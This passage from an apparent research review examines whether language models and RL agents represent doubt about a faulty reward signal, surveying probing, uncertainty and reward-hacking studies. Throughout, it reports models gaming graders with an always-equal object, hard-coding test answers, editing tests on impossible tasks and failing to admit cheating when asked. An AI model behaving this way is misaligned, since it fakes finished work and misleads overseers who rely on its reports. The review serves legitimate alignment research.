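The closest experiment on language models examines their answers rather than their activations. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) describes a game with two buttons, exactly one of which gives a point each round. A source reports the results. After four rounds its reports reverse, either because the buttons have swapped or because the source has started reporting the opposite of the truth. The reports are identical in both cases, as in the mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues. Nik Khah then adds one verified result, which shows whether the source is honest.

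Three large models recognized a lying source in at least 93% of cases. They were much worse at recognizing an honest one. Qwen2.5-72B called the source a liar 38% of the time when neither the buttons nor the source had changed and the verified result agreed with the report. It made this mistake more often when the verified result came from the sixth round than when it came from the fifth, although both were equally informative.

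Nik Khah also tested whether the models acted on a correct diagnosis. The same source reported on two new buttons, and the model had to say which one gave the reward. If the source always reverses the result, the right choice is the button it reported as losing. In cases where the model had correctly called the source a liar in a separate prompt, the two Qwen models made the right choice only 12% to 20% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B 37% to 44%. When the prompt stated what had happened to the buttons and the source, the Qwen models chose correctly about 99% of the time. The Qwen models could therefore apply the information, but they mostly failed to work it out and apply it in a single step.

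The models date from 2024 and had to answer with one letter and no written reasoning, so newer models that can reason first may do much better. The result still matters for probing, because a network could contain a readable judgment that its reward source is giving false rewards while its choices still follow them. That judgment would meet Harding's condition of carrying information but fail the condition of use, at least for this choice.

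No published study seems to have tested whether a network internally discounts a doubted reward. Nik Khah recorded no activations, and Demircan and colleagues never told Llama that its points might be false. A researcher could combine the two designs by giving a model two reporters, one always accurate and one that reports at random, and telling it that only the true points count. Two prompts could then share the same history and reported reward and differ only in who reported it. The researcher would measure the error signal where the score appears and the value signal just before the next choice.

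| What the model does | Error signal at the score | Change in value by the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts both reporters | Same for both | Same for both |
| Corrects the reward before computing the error | Smaller for the unreliable reporter | Smaller for the unreliable reporter |
| Computes the full error but learns less from it | Same for both | Smaller for the unreliable reporter |
| Represents the unreliability but doesn't use it | Same for both | Same for both |

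Only a separate probe for the reporter's reliability could distinguish the first row from the last. The experiment should also include a reporter that always reverses the result. A model that gives less weight to all unreliable reporters would make a smaller update in the usual direction, while a model that had learned that the reports are reversed would lower its value estimate after a reported win.

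A language model also has an advantage over an ordinary TD learner, which keeps only its current estimates, because the model's earlier rewards are still in its prompt. If the model infers in the tenth round that the reporter has been lying since the third, it can reinterpret all the reports since then. The effect of doubt might therefore appear as a sudden change in many values at once rather than a series of small steps.

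## Uncertainty: ignorance, chance and a faulty signal

An agent may be unable to predict its reward because it lacks data, because the outcome depends on chance, or because its grader makes mistakes that the agent has not yet learned to expect. Researchers call uncertainty from ignorance *epistemic*, and more data can remove it. More data cannot remove uncertainty from chance, which is called *aleatoric*. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ordinary text. A model that cannot complete "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks a fact, but even a perfect model would be unsure how to continue "Vänern is", because many continuations are reasonable.

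Uncertainty caused by a faulty grader can disappear while the faults remain. Once the agent has learned that the sorting test accepts the always-equal object, it can predict the false reward each time.

### Three slot machines

Let θ stand for the facts that the agent doesn't know, such as how often a slot machine pays. The variance of the reward is its average squared distance from its mean, and it splits into two parts:

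Var(R) = E_θ[Var(R | θ)] + Var_θ(E[R | θ])

The part due to chance, E_θ[Var(R | θ)], is how much the reward would still vary if the agent knew θ. The part due to ignorance, Var_θ(E[R | θ]), is how much the agent's prediction would shift as θ varies. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) splits entropy, another measure of unpredictability, in the same way, and R* appears in neither version.

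Suppose an agent faces three machines, each with a display that shows 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The displayed number is the observed reward, and the real payout is the intended reward. Machine A either always pays or never pays, and the agent considers both equally likely. The agent knows that machine B pays half the time, and that machine C never pays but always displays a win.

| Machine | Variance of R from ignorance | Variance of R from chance | Total after one pull | Doubt about the reward |
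|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always or never pays | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B: pays half the time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| C: display stuck on "win" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The machine with the most predictable reward is the only one whose reward deserves any doubt.

With most real machines, the agent's uncertainty comes from both ignorance and chance. If the agent initially considers every payout rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, ignorance contributes 0.083 to the variance and chance 0.167. After five wins in ten pulls, ignorance contributes 0.019 and chance 0.231. The total is 0.25 both times, so a measure of total uncertainty would not show that the agent had learned anything.

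Now suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that machine C's display is accurate. The variance of R is still 0, but the variance of R* is 0.25, all of it from ignorance. Pulling the lever again doesn't help, because the display will show a win either way. The agent would have to look in the coin tray. Doubt about a reward is therefore ignorance about the relation between R and R*, and observing more rewards may not reduce it.

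This suggests a test for any quantity decoded from a network. Researchers could replace the grader with a faulty one whose scores are equally predictable, and give the agent some evidence of the fault. A measure of uncertainty about R should stay the same, while a measure of doubt about the signal should rise. The true-or-false answer key with swapped labels would suit this test, because a model that knew the answers and knew about the swap could predict its score perfectly under either key.

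### Semantic entropy

A language model can express one answer in many ways, so its token probabilities mix uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to phrase it. *Semantic entropy* measures only the uncertainty about meaning. A researcher samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If a model names Paris as the capital of France in ten answers out of ten, the entropy is 0, however it phrases them. If it names Naples five times, Rome three times and Berlin twice, the entropy is 1.03, using natural logarithms.

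Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of computation. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, therefore trained linear probes to estimate from a single answer's activations whether semantic entropy was high or low. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. It was only slightly lower when the probe read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Some of the highest scores came from a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions, where a probe could do well just by recognizing the type of question.

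Kossen and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by adding to each trivia question a passage that contained the answer. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimate also fell, although its training data included no such passages.

These probes also predicted wrong answers on unfamiliar datasets better than probes trained directly on correctness, by 2 to 11 AUROC points on average, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's own uncertainty is easier to read from its activations than correctness is, because correctness depends on facts outside the model. If so, a probe for doubt should also transfer better when researchers label cases by what the model believes about the grader rather than by whether the grader was wrong.

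Semantic entropy does not distinguish ignorance from chance. A well-informed model asked to name any fruit will give many different answers. Semantic entropy also does not measure doubt about a reward. If training on the faulty sorting test has taught a model to submit the always-equal object every time, ten attempts will have a semantic entropy of 0 even though all ten rewards are wrong.

The study by Kossen and colleagues could not reveal a response to a faulty grader, because the study's labels depend only on the model's answers. A new grader would change the labels only if it changed those answers.

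### The knowable and the unknowable

Ahdritz and colleagues tried to separate ignorance from chance by using a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They looked for cases where LLaMA 7B's prediction of the next token had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, equivalent to choosing among four to eight equally likely tokens. They counted this uncertainty as ignorance if LLaMA 65B was almost certain of the next token, and as chance if the larger model was about as unsure.

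A linear probe on the smaller model's activations distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the smaller model's own entropy. The probe was trained on Wikipedia articles, but it still reached 0.79 on computer code, 0.81 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.88 on questions and answers from Stack Exchange. These figures exclude borderline cases. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, the probe's accuracy on Wikipedia fell from about 85% to about 75%. Some labels must also be wrong, since the larger model has gaps in its knowledge.

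They then tried a method that needs no larger model. It completes a copy of the text with one of the model's own guesses, adds that copy to the prompt, and checks whether the model repeats the guess. A model should repeat the guess if it lacks a fact, and ignore it if it knows that many continuations are possible. This worked moderately well for LLaMA 7B, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, but failed for the Pythia models, with an AUROC of about 0.54.

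A small experiment shows that such a signal would miss errors in the source of an answer. Ahdritz and colleagues trained a network on invented questions with one-bit answers. A marker at the start of each question showed whether its answer was fixed or randomly redrawn each time. The network learned to copy an example answer from the prompt when the marker meant "fixed" and to ignore it when the marker meant "random". But it copied the example even when the example was wrong. It had learned which questions had a stable answer, and nothing in its training taught it to check whether the source was correct.

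A third marker could supply that reason by indicating that the example always shows the opposite of the right answer. The example would then be as informative as a correct one, and a network that had learned what the marker means would reverse it. Without such a change, the study cannot separate doubt from uncertainty. A widely repeated falsehood is easy to predict, so the larger model would be confident about it and the labels would mark it as knowable.

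Human graders present a similar problem. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) trained a text classifier to estimate ignorance and chance separately. The estimate of ignorance was higher where the classifier made mistakes. The estimate of chance correlated at 0.78 with disagreement among the people who labelled the texts. That second estimate could therefore help identify texts on which graders will disagree, but not mistakes that all the graders share.

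### Four directions for uncertainty

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) went beyond the division into ignorance and chance. They looked for separate directions for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty, which includes doubts about a source's reliability.

The directions come from words instead of labelled answers. For each word, the method estimates which direction in the activations makes the model more likely to produce it. It then averages the directions for words such as "dubious" and "unreliable", subtracts the average for words such as "unequivocally", and repeats this for each category. Because the method uses no correctness labels, it avoids confusing right answers with rewarded answers, a problem that affects most probes for value.

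The four readings, combined with the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 on three recent models when the answers compared were of similar length. The best rival method for each model was 2 to 5 points behind. Controlling for length matters because the length of the model's reasoning alone reached an AUROC of 0.69 without the control, but only 0.52 with it.

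Adding one of the directions to the activations made the models hesitate over simple questions. This is evidence that the directions affect behaviour, but hesitating over an answer is not the same as distrusting the source of a score.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to doubt about a reward. Braun and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one pair, both prompts asked how much a kitten weighed, but one said that its tag gave the weight as 9 kilograms and the other said 4 kilograms. Across twelve such pairs, the average difference in activations corresponded most closely to the words "dubious" and "suspicious", out of a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. The prompts contained no such words.

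The tag stands for the observed reward here, and the kitten's real weight for the intended one. Both tags are equally easy to read, so the model is no more uncertain about one number than the other, but the tags differ in whether the number can be right. This is the only one of these language-model results in which the decoded quantity responds to a faulty signal that is as predictable as a sound one. But a 9-kilogram kitten is also strange, and the same difference in activations corresponded to "weird", "bizarre" and "prank", so the model may represent the claim as unusual without representing the tag as wrong.

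The sorting task could separate the two explanations. Suppose a test runs the model's function on [3, 1, 2] and expects [1, 3, 2]. The test is wrong if the instructions are to sort in ascending order, but right if they are to put odd numbers in ascending order followed by even ones. The two cases differ only in what the designers want. The test and its verdicts are the same, so once the model has read the test, it can predict equally well which outputs will pass. If the "dubious" reading is higher under the first instructions for this test, but higher under the second for a test that expects [1, 2, 3], the reading cannot be a response to a strange-looking test.

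*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) shows how a measure of uncertainty can assume that the model's source is reliable. It estimates a model's ignorance when answering from a supplied passage by comparing the model's activations with those expected of an ideal model. One of its three criteria is whether the model relies on the passage instead of its own memory. A model that rightly doubts a false passage and ignores it would therefore be rated as more ignorant on this criterion.

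### Predicting a range of rewards

Some reinforcement learning agents output an estimate of uncertainty about their reward, so researchers can read it without a probe. An ordinary critic gives the same value to a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and to a coin toss between 0 and 1. *Distributional* value learning trains the network to predict how likely different total rewards are. One method, C51, assigns a probability to each total on a fixed list. Another, QR-DQN, predicts quantiles, such as the total the agent will exceed nine times out of ten.

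Brains may do something similar. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* cites evidence that some dopamine neurons learn faster from results that are better than expected and others from results that are worse. The first kind would settle on optimistic predictions and the second on pessimistic ones, so together they would cover the range of possible rewards.

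A wide predicted range often isn't a good estimate of chance, let alone a sign that the agent distrusts its reward. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) audited agents trained on simplified Atari games with C51, QR-DQN and a third method, IQN. Prasad looked for situations where the predictions implied a trade-off in risk between the agent's two best actions, with one better when things go badly and the other better when they go well. Prasad then restarted the game from each situation 2,000 times per action and recorded the real results.

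Between 40% and 95% of the strongest predicted trade-offs turned out to be false. For QR-DQN, the correlation between predicted and real trade-offs was close to zero in all three games, and the audit confirmed none in 735 situations. Such networks can still learn about chance. In a corridor where the agent could see how large each gamble was, Prasad confirmed 97% of the predictions, and the correlation was 0.92. The Atari games apparently contained few real trade-offs of this kind, so the networks' predicted differences in risk were mostly training errors.

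Even a perfect distribution of predicted rewards would not measure an agent's doubt about its reward signal, because feedback can be consistently wrong. *GAINS* (2026) trained an agent to push boxes to a goal while a person could intervene. Early in training, pushing a box towards the goal sometimes succeeded but often triggered an intervention, so the critic predicted a wide range of rewards. If the person had misunderstood the task and stopped every correct push, the critic would have learned a narrow range around a low reward.

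Neither study could detect doubt about the reward signal through the critic's output, because a distributional critic, like an ordinary one, learns only from R. Replacing the grader with a faulty one that gives the same scores would not change the critic's training target.

### Uncertainty and exploration

An agent can use its uncertainty to decide what to try next. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) looked for the signals behind such decisions by applying sparse autoencoders to Llama 3.1 70B as it played a game of combining elements to discover new ones. The model's activations strongly represented uncertainty about the elements, and the activations most closely linked to its choices were in layer 1. A signal this early in the network may reflect something simple, such as how often an element has appeared in the prompt.

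*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) studied when models stay with a group of related concepts and when they switch to another. One direction in the activations grew stronger as a switch approached, and adding it made switches more common, although the size of the effect varied by model and layer. But a model may switch because it has run out of ideas, and these findings don't connect the direction to any belief about a score.

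A model's written statements about exploration are a poor substitute for such measurements. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their traces but tended to avoid uncertain options. The strength of their stated intention to explore had no detectable correlation with how novel or rare their choices were.

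None of the three studies gave the model a misleading score, so they cannot show how these signals would respond to one. Researchers could adapt the element game by announcing false discoveries for certain combinations. A model that understood the rule could predict these announcements but should not count them as progress.

### Belief states

An agent that has to work out the rules during an episode needs a running summary of its evidence, called a *belief state*. For a slot machine that either pays or doesn't, the numbers of wins and losses are enough. One win and one loss suggest the same payout rate as eight of each, but leave the agent more ignorant of the true rate. If every rate was equally likely at the start, ignorance contributes 0.050 to the variance in the first case and 0.013 in the second.

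In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues looked for belief states in recurrent networks similar to the slot-machine agent of Duan and colleagues. They trained networks on 14 families of short tasks, four of them with pairs of slot machines. The tasks were simple enough for them to calculate the ideal belief state at every step. They then trained one small network to translate the agent's internal state into the ideal state, and another to do the reverse. They also checked whether the translated states led to the same predictions, or equally rewarding choices, as the original states.

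The agents performed almost exactly as well as the ideal ones. Their internal states translated well into ideal belief states, but the reverse translation was less accurate. Mikulik and colleagues think the agents kept unnecessary details, such as the order of results when only the totals mattered.

On the slot machines, the internal states of untrained networks often translated into ideal states about as well as those of trained networks. This happens because a large untrained network gives almost every history its own internal state, and a flexible translator can recover the totals from that state. Decoding a belief state is therefore weak evidence that an agent has one, so the checks on choices and on the reverse translation are essential.

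*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to harder tasks. It compared agents trained only on reward with agents that also had a component trained to predict the next observation and reward. The second group developed internal states closer to the ideal ones, even on tasks where both groups earned about the same reward. Training on reward alone can evidently produce good behaviour without a clear representation of the beliefs behind it.

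In one of their tasks, the reward is itself a clue. One of ten slot machines pays 5 and the others pay 1. An eleventh pays very little, but the amount identifies the best machine. For example, a reward of 0.3 means machine 3 is the best. Agents trained only on reward learned to try the eleventh machine first but did not use its clue consistently. The agents with the predictive component used it consistently, so a network can learn to treat a reward as evidence about something else.

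Another task involves an unreliable source. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides treasure, and the agent can give up some reward to listen for the tiger before it chooses. If listening is right 70% of the time, hearing the tiger on the left once makes that side 70% likely, and hearing it there twice makes it 84% likely. When Kuo and colleagues changed the accuracy from 70% to 80% after training, the agents with the predictive component adapted better, scoring −15.9 on average compared with −25.6 for those without it. But the accuracy was constant during training, so a network could build it into its weights and never represent it in its activations. The errors were also random, not systematic.

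These experiments cannot show whether a belief state includes doubt about the reward, because the rewards are always accurate. But they would be easier to adapt than the others, because researchers can calculate exactly how much doubt an ideal agent would have. For example, the displays on two slot machines could show the opposite of the real payout in half of all episodes. The training program would score the agent by the real payouts, but the agent would see only the displays, apart from one real payout partway through.

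Suppose two episodes have identical displays, and one machine is known to show a win 80% of the time. The variance of its next display is 0.16 in both episodes. If the real payout matches the display, the agent's doubt should fall from 50% to 0%, and it should keep playing the machine that shows more wins. If the payout doesn't match, doubt should rise to 100%, and the agent should prefer the machine that shows fewer wins. The same translation method could test whether the agent's internal state contains this probability. An untrained network would be the baseline, because it might also preserve a record of the mismatch but would not have learned to change machines in response.

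## Telling a correct answer from an accepted one

To doubt a reward, a model has to judge whether its answer is correct and, separately, whether the grader will accept it. Beigi and colleagues measured both abilities in language models while reinforcement learning taught them to cheat. Their study seems to come closer than any other published work to locating doubt about a reward.

The models wrote programs for a grader that ran too few tests and could be fooled by three tricks, including the always-equal object. A stricter grader, not used in training, represented the intended reward. Both graders scored programs from 0 to 1, and a program counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 with the faulty grader and less than 0.1 with the strict one.

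At first, training improved the model's programming, and the share of programs that passed the strict grader rose to 49% by about step 100. That share then fell to 12%, while the share that passed the faulty grader rose to 86%. By the end, about 65% of the programs were hacks.

### Three abilities and three measurements

Beigi and colleagues divided the knowledge behind a hack into three abilities and wrote a question to test each one:

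- *Judging correctness*: does this solution do what the task asks?
- *Predicting acceptance*: would a limited grader, such as an incomplete set of tests, accept it?
- *Reasoning about the gap*: is there a concrete way for this solution to pass such a grader while failing the task?

The researchers first looked for these abilities in the reasoning the model wrote while working. They then asked the model directly about the same tasks and solutions, without showing it any scores or test results. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the reasoning and the answers from 0 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as showing the ability. The two judges agreed on 94% of these decisions, and human reviewers agreed with the judges on 92% of a sample.

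The third measurement used the model's activations at the end of each question, before it began to answer. Beigi and colleagues computed a direction for each ability from the marks at step 200, then applied the same directions to earlier versions of the model.

| Ability | Appears in activations | Appears in direct answers | AUROC on held-out examples | AUROC on a held-out trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
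| Judging correctness | Step 22 | Step 27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Predicting acceptance | Step 43 | Step 47 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning about the gap | Step 96 | Step 103 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Directions fitted to shuffled labels performed close to chance. The model didn't start to hack regularly, meaning in at least 25% of its programs at two evaluations in a row, until about step 164. It could already explain how a hack would work about 60 steps earlier. About a third of the explanations it gave when asked directly never appeared in its written reasoning.

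Beigi and colleagues combined the three abilities into one score by counting how often the model's direct answers showed all three across a fixed set of hacks. This score predicted later hacking better than the model's current hacking rate did. Versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high score were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. Over the same interval, versions that started at 15% to 30% but had a low score reached 25%.

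The researchers also removed all three directions from the activations while the model wrote programs. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions or directions fitted to shuffled labels. Coding accuracy on tasks without a grader fell only from 61% to 59%, whereas removing a direction for coding success lowered it to 44%. Adding the three directions increased hacking. With the directions removed, the model failed more often in ordinary ways instead of replacing its hacks with honest solutions, and it wrote fewer programs that passed the faulty grader by solving part of the task.

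### How the model's view of its hacks changed

Beigi and colleagues also classified what the model wrote about whether the hacks in the fixed set were correct. Because the set never changed, any difference between steps came from the model.

| The model's view of the hack | Step 40 | Step 80 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It solves the task | 82% | 53% | 14% |
| Uncertain | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| It does not solve the task | 11% | 34% | 74% |

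The model's reasoning about its own programs changed in the same way. Soon after it discovered the always-equal object, it explained why the object was a proper solution. Later it became unsure. Towards the end of training, it acknowledged that the output failed the task but that the grader would accept it.

The model became more likely to call the hack wrong as training rewarded hacks more often. This is surprising, because repeatedly earning full scores from a faulty test could easily have taught the model to regard the always-equal object as the right answer. Perhaps practice with the hack taught the model how it worked, and it is hard to understand why an object passes every comparison without noticing that it sorts nothing.

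Knowing about the gap did not always lead to hacking. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 had the highest combined score, 0.82, but hacked less often than the other instruction-tuned models, at 48% of the time. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 0.10 and hacked 8% of the time, so very small models may lack the knowledge altogether.

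### Is this doubt about the reward?

A model that calls a program wrong and expects the grader to accept it has in effect predicted that R will be 1 and R* will be 0. By the definition used here, its doubt about that reward should be close to 100%. At step 40, when it usually called the same hacks correct, its doubt should have been low. On this reading, Beigi and colleagues observed doubt developing during training. The evidence also includes the model's activations, which contain readable directions for all three abilities. These directions affect what the model does. The marks for judging correctness and for reasoning about the gap had a correlation of only 0.28, so the three sets of marks don't just measure a general awareness of cheating.

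But the directions' names are slightly misleading. The judges gave a high mark for correctness when the model made a clear and well-justified assessment, whatever it concluded. A careful argument that the always-equal object solves the task could earn the same mark as a careful argument that it doesn't. This would explain how the model could pass the threshold for judging correctness at step 27 and still call 82% of the hacks correct at step 40. The judges marked predictions of acceptance the same way.

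The next table applies the marking scheme to four clear, well-argued assessments.

| What the model writes | Correctness mark | Acceptance mark | Gap mark | Doubt implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The honest sort is right and will pass | High | High | Low | Low |
| The always-equal object is right and will pass | High | High | Low | Low |
| The always-equal object is wrong and will pass | High | High | High | High |
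| The honest sort is right, but a typo in the test will make it fail | High | High | Low | High |

The marks for correctness and acceptance are the same in every row, so no combination of those two directions would yield doubt. Reasoning about the gap comes closer, but it misses the last row because the question is only about how bad work could pass. Researchers would need the four-cell design described earlier to cover that row, since that design includes correct answers that the grader rejects.

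Another objection is that the researchers read the activations while the model was reviewing a solution it had been given, in response to a question that raised the possibility of a mismatch. A model might be able to find the flaw when asked but not consider it while writing a program. The ablation partly addresses this objection, because removing the directions changed how the model programmed.

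Hacking became less common in the experiment, whereas we would expect removing distrust to make it more common. If a model cares about the intended task and distrusts the faulty test, removing that distrust should make it rely more on the test and become more willing to submit whatever passes. The drop in hacking makes sense if the directions carry knowledge of how to get past the grader, which a model needs in order to hack whether or not it thinks the resulting score is wrong.

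### What happened when the reward changed

Beigi and colleagues copied the model at about step 180, when it was hacking 40% of the time, and continued training each copy with a different reward. They did not tell the copies about the change. If the combined score measured doubt about the current reward, it should have fallen in the copy given a sound reward and risen in the copy given a random one.

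| Reward after step 180 | What doubt should do | Combined score (0.74 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| The same faulty grader | Stay high | 0.78 |
| The strict grader | Fall | About 0.73 |
| A random number between 0 and 1 | Rise | About 0.15 |

The score hardly changed under a sound reward but fell to the level of an honest model under a meaningless one. Hacking itself fell quickly under the strict grader, from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. When the researchers brought back the faulty grader after 80 steps, regular hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 originally. The model had evidently kept its knowledge of the tricks during training with the strict grader.

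One might object that the model had no way to detect the change in the grader, because it is never shown its reward and its prompts stayed the same. After 180 steps of training on a faulty test, it might reasonably expect the next test to be faulty too, and that expectation should still count as doubt even though it is out of date.

This reply has some merit, but training on a new reward can change a model's weights, and so update its knowledge of what works, even if the model never reads a score. In each of three other copies, Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the tricks and left one that still worked. Between 85% and 91% of each copy's hacks then used the remaining trick, and each copy got better at explaining that trick 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more.

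The wording of the question is a simpler explanation for the flat score. Beigi and colleagues asked whether "a limited proxy evaluator" would accept the solution, not whether the model's own grader would. An always-equal object can fool an incomplete set of tests no matter which grader is training the model, so the right answer was the same in every copy. The experiment therefore could not have detected a return of the model's trust in its grader. For the same reason, the collapse under random rewards is unlikely to reflect a change in that trust. More likely, updates in random directions damaged a skill that consistent rewards had built.

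Researchers could repeat the experiment but ask the model whether the program that actually scores its work in this environment will accept the solution, and whether it would be right to. Under the strict grader, a model with an up-to-date view should stop predicting that the always-equal object will pass. If it still predicts this, the reply about hidden rewards becomes more convincing.

### A reward for an answer the model computes to be wrong

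In these experiments, the grader's errors let the model earn rewards for bad work. A mistake in an answer key instead penalizes the right answer. Anthropic found cases of this in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and described them in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.

In one case, the model had to find the area of a triangle. Its working led to the equation −½S = −12, so S = 24. The answer key wrongly gave 48, and training had rewarded the model for that answer. The model calculated 24 repeatedly, but each time wrote 48. Its reasoning included objections in capital letters and a decision to settle for 48, which it then reversed. In its final solution, it derived 24 in one line and gave the area as 48 in the next. Anthropic calls this behaviour *answer thrashing* and often observed it on problems where the rewarded answer was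 wrong.

An attribution graph traces an output back to the features that contributed to it. In these episodes, it traced the answer 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. An activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, described a familiar geometry problem and added that "the standard answer is 48". A sparse autoencoder also showed features for panic and anxiety, for admitting to a slip of the tongue or a typing error, and in some episodes for frustration.

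The model held two answers at once, one from its calculation and one from its training. Doubting the reward would require such a conflict, and Beigi and colleagues did not cover this case. But the model wrote that it kept typing 48 by accident, and joked that a demon had possessed it. The feature for admitting to slips also fits the interpretation that 48 was the model's own mistake. The model did not blame the answer key, though a model that doubted its reward would at least have considered that the key was wrong.

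The description "the standard answer is 48" comes closest to a prediction of what the grader would accept. It could equally mean that 48 is the number the model remembers for this problem. The model had never read its score or the answer key, so the faulty reward may have left only a strong habit of writing 48, with no record of its origin.

A later finding weakens the link to faulty rewards. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than for Opus 4.6. It also occurred over things like variable names in code, where no wrong answer key was involved. Anthropic now thinks memorized sequences in general can cause it. Thrashing is therefore a reason to check the answer key, but not proof that the key is wrong.

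Anthropic also averaged the activations from 40 episodes and compared them with directions for emotion concepts. "Stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first wrote the unwanted answer, stayed high during the struggle, and returned to normal when the model recovered. "Safe", "content" and "calm" did the reverse. These signals follow the conflict closely but aren't specific to it. In another transcript, a command-line tool returned no output 847 times in a row, and the direction for "desperate" gradually strengthened, although the obstacle was a broken tool rather than a false score.

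Even an unspecific signal can be useful for finding bad training tasks, and Anthropic did sometimes use signs of negative emotion to find and fix poorly framed ones. But this method can miss bad tasks, because thrashing occurs only if the model still calculates the right answer. If training had taught the model to justify 48 as well as to write it, there would be no conflict to detect.

A controlled version of the triangle case could show whether models ever attribute such a conflict to the grader. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with a correct answer key and one with a key that contains some errors, then ask each copy to solve a problem and predict whether its key will agree. A copy that calculates 24 would have represented a mismatch if it predicts that the key has 48, but not if it can only report an urge to write 48.

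### How often models report a bad test

Coding agents can often read the test that will score them, so they don't have to guess where a conflict comes from. ImpossibleBench gives them a clear reason to doubt the tests. *One-off* tasks have one wrong expected value, and *conflicting* tasks have two tests that contradict each other. An agent that recognizes the problem could report it instead of cheating.

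How often agents cheat depends heavily on their instructions. Zhong and colleagues varied the instructions for programming-contest problems whose tests conflicted with the problem statement. GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of the problems under loose instructions, but on only 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test. The same change reduced cheating by OpenAI's o3 from over 85% to 33%.

Instructions alone had less effect on the larger repository tasks, where GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time. Zhong and colleagues then let the agents end an attempt by submitting a phrase if they found an error in the task. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. GPT-5 must already have been able to notice many of the bad tests, since neither the tests nor the model had changed. Without the phrase, it kept receiving messages about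 failed tests and had to continue.

An agent may not notice that a test contradicts its task. One altered test required the database framework in Django to prefer an outdated setting that the task was meant to replace. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to satisfy the test and explained that this preserved compatibility with older software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. If it had misunderstood, it would have had no doubt about the test to report.

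*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) compares recognizing a conflict with acting on it. On repository tasks with altered tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 81% of the time. When asked instead to inspect such tasks and judge whether the tests contradicted the description, the same model caught about 60% of the conflicts (it missed 39.8%) and raised false alarms on 2.3% of the unaltered tasks. If the 81% and 60% figures cover the same tasks, the model cheated on at least 41% of them (81 + 60 − 100) even though it could recognize the conflict when asked.

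These figures are based on majority votes over five attempts, so the model may recognize fewer conflicts in a single attempt. The model also had little basis for calling 51 of the 349 altered tests wrong, because they concerned behaviour that the task description never mentioned.

Agents are much more open when they have to explain their actions. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) required two open-weight models to give a reason for every command they ran and every file they changed. In 44 of the 49 runs that involved cheating, the reasons disclosed it. One model wrote that it was replacing a formula with a table of expected values to pass the tests. In three of the other five runs, the model edited a test and explained only that the test was wrong, which openly expresses doubt about the grader but doesn't admit to breaking the rules. Qwen3-235B ended 72 of its 197 runs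 without changing any file. It may have concluded that the task was impossible or simply given up.

The contrast between volunteering information and answering a question is even sharper in newer models. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) examined 55 cheats by three Claude 5.5 models on impossible tasks. When asked for a final report, the models always described the special case they had written. One model wrote that the tests passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned the special case while working in any of their 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote no visible text.

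A report written afterwards doesn't establish what the model represented when it cheated, because the model could have reread its code and worked out the problem only then. These cases would still be valuable for a probing study, which could test whether a pattern in the activations indicates doubt while the model is silently writing the special case, before anyone asks for a report.

Models are not always this frank. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute found that models did not reliably admit to attempts to cheat when asked. They called the attempt wrong in fewer than half of cases and often described their actions as permitted. Some may have honestly misunderstood what was allowed. A model that believes its users only want the tests to pass will expect a hard-coded answer to satisfy the designers as well as the grader, so it can describe the trick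 in full without doubting the reward.

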